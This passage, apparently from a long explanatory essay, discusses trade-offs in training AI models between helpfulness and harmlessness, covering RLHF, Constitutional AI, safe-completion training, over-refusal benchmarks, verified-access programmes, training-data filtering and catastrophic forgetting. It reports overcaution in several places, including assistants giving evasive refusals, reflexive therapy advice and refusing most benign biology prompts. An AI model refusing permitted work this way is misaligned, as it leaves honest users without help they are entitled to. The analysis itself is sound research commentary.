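In the next stage, the assistant answers many prompts and the reward model scores each answer. Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far training moves the assistant from its starting point. It is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In Anthropic's experiments the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point, so it barely restricted how far the assistant could shift towards answers the reward model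 scored highly. If the workers' choices favoured a bad habit, the assistant could learn it.

### Why early assistants became evasive

Anthropic collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, workers asked a model for advice or gave it a task, and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they tried to get the model to behave badly, for example by helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer so that the reward model could learn to score it lower. The workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

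Reward models trained on only one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model that had learned nothing about harm would rank half of the harmlessness pairs correctly, so a much lower result means that it usually gave the higher score to the answer people considered more harmful. The two datasets therefore rewarded opposite behaviour, but a model need not fail on either, because the rule "answer harmless requests and decline harmful ones" fits both. The researchers suggest that reward models trained on the mixture learned something similar, recognising the kind of request and then scoring the answer accordingly.

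When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times its original weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion. Because the loss was so much smaller in the larger model, it is at least partly incidental.

Even so, many early assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to any slightly sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed their data. An assistant can probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognising harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that". Helpfulness is harder to learn, so training had pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness still had room to improve.

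The workers had also continued each hostile conversation from the more harmful answer, so after the first turn the data contained no examples of a really good reply to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the model to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the user out of it. They partly corrected the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

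The same project tested whether this training damaged other abilities. On seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and text completion, small models lost accuracy on average. Models with 13 and 52 billion weights improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. The small models may have been at a disadvantage because nearly all the answers the workers chose between came from 52-billion-weight models. The baseline had no preference training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of harmlessness training from that of the other preference training.

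### Harmless answers that explain themselves

Eight months later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), also from Anthropic, reported that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. When the workers only had to choose the more harmless answer, an empty refusal was a safe choice. The researchers instead wanted an assistant that still declined harmful requests but always engaged with them and explained its objections.

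The researchers replaced human judgements about harm with a short list of written principles, the "constitution". First, a model trained only for helpfulness answered harmful prompts, criticised each answer according to one of the principles and rewrote it. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The original answer recommends an app, while the rewritten one calls hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers.

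A language model then compared pairs of the new model's answers for harmlessness, using one of 16 principles each time. The reward model for reinforcement learning was trained on these 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than assistants trained on human feedback about both goals. Bai and colleagues also report that the new assistants were almost never evasive. However, the comparison favoured the new method, because the workers who judged the assistants were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the older assistants had learned from workers who rewarded evasion. The result shows that the earlier definition of harmlessness caused part of the conflict, but it does not measure how much a better method would help if the definition stayed the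 same.

When trained too much with the new method, the assistants became overly harsh or added stock phrases to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI later changed the training target in a different way and tested the change with better controls. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI had trained earlier models to decide from the request whether to comply fully or refuse. They gave o3, one of these models, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously.

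OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for the public, points out that such a user might be planning a fireworks display or building explosives. The request is dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose and the text does not show which. A model that can only comply or refuse will either endanger the public by answering harmful users or fail honest users by refusing them.

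Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. Fine-tuning first teaches the model three ways to respond: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1 according to a written policy. Another scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1, and useful alternatives count as help. The reward is the product:

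reward = h × s

These invented scores show how it works for a request that the assistant cannot safely answer in full:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with general advice and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If training rewarded only a correct refusal, the last two answers would get the same score, and training would not teach the model to prefer the more useful one. Multiplying the scores also prevents helpfulness from making up for danger. If the developer added them instead, the complete instructions would score 1.0, almost as much as the 1.1 for the bare refusal.

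Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. The two versions had the same architecture, pre-training data and amount of safety training, and the rest of their later training was also the same. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two released models that differ in many other ways.

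The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. An automatic grader marked every answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. These are the changes from refusal training to safe-completion training:

| Apparent intent of the user | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, released models | Helpfulness, released models |
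|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Gain | Gain |
| Unclear (dual-use) | Gain | Small gain | Gain of 9 percentage points | Gain |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | Gain of 10 percentage points | Large gain |

On malicious prompts, a bare refusal scores 1 for helpfulness, an answer that explains the risks scores 2, and one that offers suitable alternatives scores 3, so the score can rise sharply without the model giving criminals more of what they wanted. A developer who counted only direct help would see little value in this gain. The dual-use result is more important because safety and helpfulness both improved when little besides the training target had changed, which made the refusal-trained model a dominated option on these prompts.

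Human reviewers reached similar conclusions about 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the names of the models:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In another test of 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the controlled pair were equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. The one exception was a small fall in safety when users made openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably of low severity.

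OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the model to follow it and used it to grade the answers. The company had also loosened its policy on illicit behaviour. The old version required the model to refuse any request that closely resembled one for advice on wrongdoing, while the new one allows general information that would not make a harmful act much easier. Some of the gain in helpfulness may therefore come from this change. It is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because human reviewers applied their own idea of safety and still found the new model at least as safe. However, OpenAI also recruited those reviewers and supplied the prompts.

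The comparison of released models is weaker evidence, because GPT-5 is more capable than o3. On malicious prompts, safety rose by 10 points between those two models but hardly changed in the controlled pair. Other improvements in GPT-5 probably account for some of that difference, although a stronger model may also learn more from the same method. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of similar work that trains models to explain their refusals and offer safer alternatives.

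### Reward models that still struggle with both goals

A more recent experiment seems to show that the conflict persists. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's 2022 data. Some learned only helpfulness, some only harmlessness and some both. The models trained on both did not consistently match the specialists, even though they had all of the specialists' data. These are the accuracies in one family of models, each tested on the kind of data that it had learned from:

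| Number of weights | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

The shortfall relative to the average of the two specialists shrinks from about 6 points to 4 and then 1. The older GPT-2 family shows no such trend, with shortfalls between 3.5 and 6 points at its three sizes.

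The specialists are also less impressive than their scores suggest. XSTest is a set of prompts that checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. On pairs of answers to such prompts, the reward models chose correctly this often:

| Training data | When the model should refuse | When the model should answer |
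|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

A reward model that always favoured refusal would score 100 and 0 per cent, and the harmlessness specialist comes close to that. Averaged over the two columns, each specialist is right about half the time, while the model trained on both is right 75 per cent of the time. A model would have to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones almost perfectly to match both specialists.

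Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the networks. They identified the neurons that were most active on each goal's data. About half were shared by both goals, compared with 30 per cent expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the models trained on both goals lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

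The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into a model trained on both goals. On harmlessness tasks, activity from the two specialists tended to push that model's accuracy in opposite directions, which suggests that the goals compete for the same neurons. This pattern was almost absent on helpfulness tasks.

This competition may explain why it is hard to train small models to meet both goals, but it does not show that the conflict is fundamental. The largest model in the experiment had 1.7 billion weights, about a thirtieth as many as Anthropic's largest in 2022. The training data also came from the period when workers rewarded evasive answers, so the experiment could not test whether a better target would remove the conflict.

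### How often current models refuse safe requests

To measure over-refusal, researchers give a model safe requests that sound sensitive and count how many it declines. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from a larger collection called OR-Bench. Another language model classifies each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count toward the over-refusal rate. The rate means little by itself because a model that answers everything scores zero, so a useful report also gives the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely.

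According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 per cent of harmful requests, up from 97.27 per cent for Opus 4. It refused 0.08 per cent of benign requests, compared with 0.05 per cent for Opus 4, a difference within the margin of error. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that the later Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78 per cent of harmful requests and refused 0.23 per cent of benign ones. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

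Independent tests find similarly low refusal rates on ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06 per cent of them and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44 per cent overall but 2 per cent in Zulu, so a low average can hide a higher refusal rate for some users.

Models refuse harmless requests much more often in fields where knowledge is easy to misuse. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 per cent of benign prompts about biological research, though the test used only 12 such prompts, with five attempts each. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests on cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

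Some refusals come from filters separate from the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one testing company saw Claude Fable 5 refuse nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions in June 2026. On another test, the system flagged science tasks and passed them to an older model. Anthropic said the filters on the later Fable 5.1 would still block some benign uses as a precaution. A developer can loosen such a filter without retraining the model, so these refusals do not show that the model itself cannot be both helpful and harmless.

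Low refusal rates do not show why the conflict weakened either, because today's models differ from those of 2022 in size, data and training. The strongest evidence on the cause is a controlled comparison by Yuan and colleagues, which kept the architecture and the amount of safety training the same but changed the training target. The new target made answers to dual-use requests both safer and more helpful, so at least that part of the conflict was incidental.

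## Helpfulness and harmlessness: requests that can serve good or harm

Even the best training cannot reveal who is sending a dual-use request, or why. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. If both send the same text and the model receives no other information, its answers may vary at random, but both people have the same chance of getting any particular one.

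A request that could come from an honest or a malicious user causes a conflict only when both need the same details. Otherwise, a developer could train the model to give an answer that helps only the honest user, as in Mattsson and colleagues' example of bullying at work. When the useful details are also the dangerous ones, the model can give them to both users or to neither.

Users can add information by explaining their job or purpose. But as Wybitul points out, a malicious user can invent such an explanation.

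### The cost of not knowing who is asking

Suppose 1,000 people send the same request and 10 of them are malicious. A detailed answer is worth 1 point to each honest user and lets each malicious user do 50 points of harm. An overview is worth 0.6 points to each honest user and lets each malicious user do 2 points of harm. The table compares five policies:

| Policy | Benefit to honest users | Harm | Total |
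|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer for everyone | 990 | 500 | 490 |
| Overview for everyone | 594 | 20 | 574 |
| Refusal for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer for 800 verified honest users, overview for the rest | 914 | 20 | 894 |
| Detailed answer for every honest user, refusal for every malicious one | 990 | 0 | 990 |

A model given only the text can follow only the first three policies, and the overview is the best of them. Choosing at random between the overview and the detailed answer doesn't help, because the expected total is then between 490 and 574. The last policy requires information about everyone's aims. Lacking that information lowers the best possible total by 416 points, from 990 to 574, and no training method can recover any of that loss if these are the only answers available.

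The loss is therefore fundamental given the information available. Safe-completion training can make the overview more useful, but the system needs new information to treat the two kinds of user differently. Verification provides it, like the extra hospital test that distinguishes two patients with identical earlier results. If the developer can verify 800 of the honest users, the total rises to 894, which recovers 320 of the 416 points.

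This improvement does not depend on how one weighs benefit against harm. With benefit and harm as separate goals, the first three policies all lie on the Pareto frontier without verification, because each gives more benefit or less harm than each of the others. Verification dominates giving everyone the overview, since it does the same harm and gives 320 more points of benefit. It does not dominate giving everyone the detailed answer, which still benefits honest users slightly more.

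### Disputed weights and imperfect checks

The choice between the detailed answer and the overview depends on the weights, and people disagree about them. If each malicious user did 40 points of harm with the detailed answer instead of 50, that answer would beat the overview by 590 to 574. It would also win, by 592 to 579, if only 8 of the 1,000 users were malicious. Developers can only estimate these numbers.

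Some people would reject the calculation because they do not think small benefits to many people can make up for serious harm to a few. A developer who agreed with them might refuse everyone. Verification would still help that developer, because giving the detailed answer to the 800 verified users and refusing everyone else would add 800 points of benefit and no harm.

The harm also depends on what malicious users could do without the model. If a textbook or another model offers the same details, a refusal prevents little harm. It also hurts honest users less, because they can use the same alternatives.

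The example assumes that only honest users pass the check. Each malicious user who passes does 50 points of harm instead of 2, which lowers the total by 48. Since verification adds 320 points, it is still worthwhile if 6 of the 10 malicious users pass, but not if 7 do. Catastrophic harms leave much less room for error. If a detailed answer let one malicious user do a million points of harm, verification would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a person passing was below about 1 in 3,000.

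Honest users also have to prove who they are. Each gains only 0.4 points from the detailed answer, so those who find the check more trouble than that will settle for the overview. Wybitul adds that linking names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and that researchers in some countries may not be able to get the required certificates.

Whether verification leaves anyone worse off depends on what users can get now. If the system would otherwise refuse, verification only gives honest users another option, since they can still accept the refusal. But if everyone can already get the detailed answer, requiring verification takes it away from those who don't complete the check. In the example, the 190 unverified honest users would lose 76 points in total, while harm would fall by 480.

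Wybitul considers such a restriction worthwhile in pathogen biology, where attackers can split a dangerous question into several ordinary-looking ones. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries.

### Programmes for verified professionals

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, ran into this problem in 2026 while investigating an attack on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent the attacker's commands and code to leading commercial models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, and finished in hours what would usually take days.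 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security" (Fortune, 2026). An attacker could have downloaded GLM-5.2 too, so the refusals hindered the defenders without denying attackers a capable model.

In August 2026, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its access programme for security professionals, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, could block legitimate defensive work. Daybreak Blue removes these filters for approved defenders. Daybreak Red gives approved users GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer high-risk requests. OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests involving advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or combining several software flaws into one attack:

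| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refused. Verifying users therefore helps only if the developer also changes how the system responds to them. The test covers the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it does not show how useful Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence. A model that refuses less is not always more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting software flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the model's reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed.

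Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
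| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The checks become stricter as the possible harm grows. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must also provide evidence of their expertise, such as a recognised accreditation, and confirm that they carry out background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. Every tier forbids some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

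An identity check cannot establish what someone intends to do. Both companies therefore monitor approved users' activity with the models, and OpenAI also requires legal declarations. Verification does not address the risk that a model with fewer safeguards will exceed its instructions, so OpenAI recommends running it in an isolated environment. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026), argues that the most important controls belong in the user's own systems.

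The programmes still leave out many honest users. Independent researchers cannot apply for the higher tiers at either company. OpenAI says its newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, refuse fewer requests only for Daybreak Red users, so individuals approved for Blue get the same safeguards on them as the general public. Anthropic warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, and that approved users may still get some refusals.

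Biologists face similar restrictions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. The program offers a less restricted service, but only to selected institutions with service agreements with the company.

Restricted access can also fail. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a limited release to selected companies. Anthropic considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the group did not use the model for cybersecurity, and Anthropic was investigating possible access through an outside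 supplier. Checking applicants more carefully would not prevent this kind of failure.

Verified access also depends on recognising which requests need it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient external filter for harmful requests exists for some models, but the theorem concerns specially constructed cases.

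### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can verify users only while they control access to the model. Once they publish the weights, anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing, and no one can recall the copies. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. In the example, this is like giving everyone only the overview, including the 800 people who could have proved their honesty.

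The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows why filtering may still be attractive for open-weight models. The researchers retrained filtered models on dangerous biology texts to test whether attackers could restore the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models protected by existing methods applied after pre-training could resist. The classifier that reviewed suspect documents used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the models.

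However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, so both a virologist and an attacker could get help with papers they already had. O'Brien and colleagues found that also using a training method that disrupts the network's processing of harmful text gave some protection against this. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents.

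Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used a similar approach for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. These are the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
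| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The version without the cuts is close to a matched baseline, so the comparison suggests that the cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points. The share of failed tasks doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

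Moonshot's training method may explain why so much of the skill remained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training. Leaving material out of post-training could not erase what K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start. Hacking may also be harder to remove than specialised biology, because it draws on the programming skills Moonshot was trying to improve.

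### Whether the lost skill is a cost

If the cuts were meant to make the model worse at hacking, the loss of 9.5 points is the intended safety gain. But defenders use the same skill when they write working attacks to check whether a flaw is real and how urgently it needs repair. OpenAI permits this use under Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that capabilities that help defenders can also help attackers.

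The lost skill is therefore the hazard itself, and defenders lose it too. Even a more precise filter would have to remove it, because attackers and defenders use the same skill. Damage to ordinary programming, by contrast, would be a side effect that a better filter might prevent. The released model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. It is clearly still a strong programmer, but only a comparison with the uncut version on the same test would show whether the cuts did any damage.

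How much the cuts help or hurt also depends on the other models that people can download. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored 4.8 points above DeepSeek's open model, but as released it scored 4.7 points below. Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and by this comparison it succeeded. But attackers and defenders can both still use DeepSeek's model, so the harm prevented and the benefit lost may both be smaller than the 9.5-point drop suggests.

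A developer that keeps control of the weights could withhold dangerous knowledge from the public but provide it to verified users. The simplest way is to train two models, one without the knowledge and one with it. Wybitul considers this robust but impractical, because covering many subjects could require dozens of models. Wybitul instead proposes a single model that stores each kind of dangerous knowledge in a separate module and stops if an unauthorised user's request activates one of these modules. An attacker who prevented a module from activating would also lose access to the knowledge inside it. The design is still theoretical, and it could not protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the authorisation check.

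## Forgetting: whether learning new things must erase old ones

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill, but the model kept most of it. Developers more often have the opposite problem, where training a model on something new, including safety, damages skills they wanted to keep. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

Forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many skills. Fine-tuning changes those weights to reduce error on the new examples, without accounting for errors on old tasks. Suppose a tiny model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. In the old task, the inputs (1, 1) must give 2, and the weights (1, 1) achieve this. In the new task, the inputs (1, 0) must give 3. Because the second input is zero, training on this example changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The model now solves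 the new task, but the old inputs give 4 instead of 2. The weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks, but training on the new example alone doesn't lead to them.

### One network can hold both skills

Training this model on both examples together gives the weights (3, −1). Joint training can likewise show that a single set of weights in a real network can handle two tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and to recognise types of clothing, both at once. When they trained it further on the digits alone, it got worse at recognising clothing. The network had already learned both skills, so lack of capacity cannot explain the loss. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that forgetting can occur even when a single classifier could separate the examples in every task.

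However, joint training needs the old data. A developer may have deleted it for privacy reasons, or may have downloaded a model whose maker never published the training data. Retraining on everything for each new skill also takes far more computation than training on the new examples alone.

A model can run out of capacity too. If a third task requires the inputs (0, 1) to give 5, the second weight must be 5, but the first two tasks together require it to be −1. No pair of weights solves all three tasks, so the trade-off is fundamental for a model of this type and size. A slightly larger model that also adds a constant to every answer can solve all three, with weights of −3 and −1 and a constant of 6.

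### Why learning in sequence is harder

Researchers call the ability to keep old skills stability and the ability to learn new ones plasticity. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, express the tension between them as a single score:

score = performance on the new task − λ × total loss on earlier tasks

Suppose one training run reaches 80 points on the new task and loses 10 on earlier ones, while a gentler run reaches 73 and loses nothing. The gentler run is better if λ is 1, but the first run is better if λ is 0.5. A developer must choose between them only if no method reaches 80 without losing points on earlier tasks.

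*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) makes the strongest theoretical case that forgetting is hard to avoid. It defines an optimal learner as one that, after every task, still meets a chosen standard on all the tasks so far. Each task has a set of weight settings that meet the standard, and an optimal learner must always find a setting that belongs to all the sets so far.

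Their first theorem states that this problem is NP-hard if the sets can have sufficiently complicated shapes. This means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve many other problems for which no fast algorithm is known. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that even simple linear models meet the condition, but their example does not support this. The task in it is to find weights that keep every prediction error below a limit, and a learner that had stored all the data could do this efficiently by linear programming, a standard method. The claim is more plausible for neural networks, whose sets of good weights are much more complicated. Even then, NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Knoblauch and colleagues note that many NP-hard problems have good approximate solutions.

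The second theorem is about how much a learner must remember. In the tiny model, the weights (1, 1) solve the old task, but they would also solve an alternative task in which the inputs (2, 1) must give 3. Once the new task fixes the first weight at 3, the second must be −1 for the old task or −3 for the alternative. A learner that kept only its weights could not tell which value it needed. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal learner must remember enough to reconstruct every distinct kind of solution that past tasks have not ruled out, though it need not store every example. The conditions allow for almost any future task, so a learner whose tasks are closely related may need to remember less.

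This helps explain the record of two older remedies, rehearsal and elastic weight consolidation. Rehearsal mixes some old examples into the new training. If the tiny model alternates between its two examples, making the smallest change that solves each, its error on the old task after each round falls from 2 to 1, then 0.5, and on towards zero. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each weight matters to old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones, without storing any examples. In the tiny model both weights matter equally. If the penalty counts as much as the new task's error, training stops at (2, 1), which misses both targets by 1. The method protects each weight separately, so it doesn't lower the second to make up for raising the first. Knoblauch and colleagues cite a large 2019 comparison in which rehearsal and similar methods were far more reliable than such penalties.

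### Reinforcement learning and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the training method affects how much a model forgets, even when training includes no old data. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written answers, which often come from another model. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy: the model trains on answers it has just produced and is rewarded for the correct ones.

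They taught a language model with 3 billion weights mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. For both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, they trained dozens of versions with different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. They compared the methods' Pareto frontiers, the best combinations of new-task performance and retained skills that each method reached, so that one badly tuned run could not decide the result. They measured forgetting in the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the old skills. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of old skills.

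To find out why, they returned to the small network. It had ten possible labels for a digit, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. The network could therefore become accurate in many ways. This invented example shows two of them for an even digit:

| | Before training | Close solution | Distant solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of label 0 | 16% | 19.8% | 98.2% |
| Probability of each other even label | 16% | 19.8% | 0.2% |
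| Probability of each odd label | 4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Probability of a correct answer | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.43 | 3.11 |

The last row is the sum of p₀ × ln(p₀ / p) over the ten labels, where p₀ is a label's probability before training and p is its probability afterwards. Both solutions are equally accurate, but the second is much further from the original network. Supervised fine-tuning on the rule "call every even digit 0" leads to the second solution. Reinforcement learning rewards whichever even labels the network already produces, so it doesn't push the network to abandon most of them.

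In the small network, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. The size of the change in the weights accounted for 34 to 58 per cent, depending on how it was measured. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent. A developer can calculate KL divergence using only data from the new task.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether KL divergence mattered more than the training method. When they used supervised fine-tuning with the correct labels that would keep the small network closest to its starting point, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. They also considered whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it penalises wrong answers. On the chemistry task, an on-policy method without penalties did about as well as one with them, while a method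 that used penalties but trained on a fixed set of answers resembled supervised fine-tuning. They also proved that reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward converges to the fully correct solution closest to the starting point, but the proof relies on conditions that neural networks generally do not meet.

### Where the two main studies disagree

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, a study that first appeared in October 2025, agree that on-policy data reduces forgetting but doubt that KL divergence fully explains it. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on one task at a time and tested them on the others, as well as on mathematics and safety. These are the changes, in percentage points, for the Llama model with 8 billion weights:

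| New task | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, reinforcement | Loss elsewhere, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means a small improvement. Supervised fine-tuning gained more on instructions, so the instructions row does not compare the methods at equal performance. In the other two rows, reinforcement learning was better on both measures, so supervised fine-tuning was a dominated option.

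Across two smaller models, three training methods and three tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a straight line would account for 27 per cent of the variation. But the correlation pools tasks with very different scales. KL divergence reached 1,255 on the arithmetic puzzles and never exceeded 62 on the other two tasks, although the losses were of similar size. When calculated separately for each task from the same published figures, the correlations are 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both general knowledge and arithmetic, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from pooling.

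Some disagreement remains. Each separate correlation rests on six results and largely reflects the gap between reinforcement learning and the other training methods. Chen and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model itself had given before training. In four of six cases, the version with the higher KL divergence forgot less.

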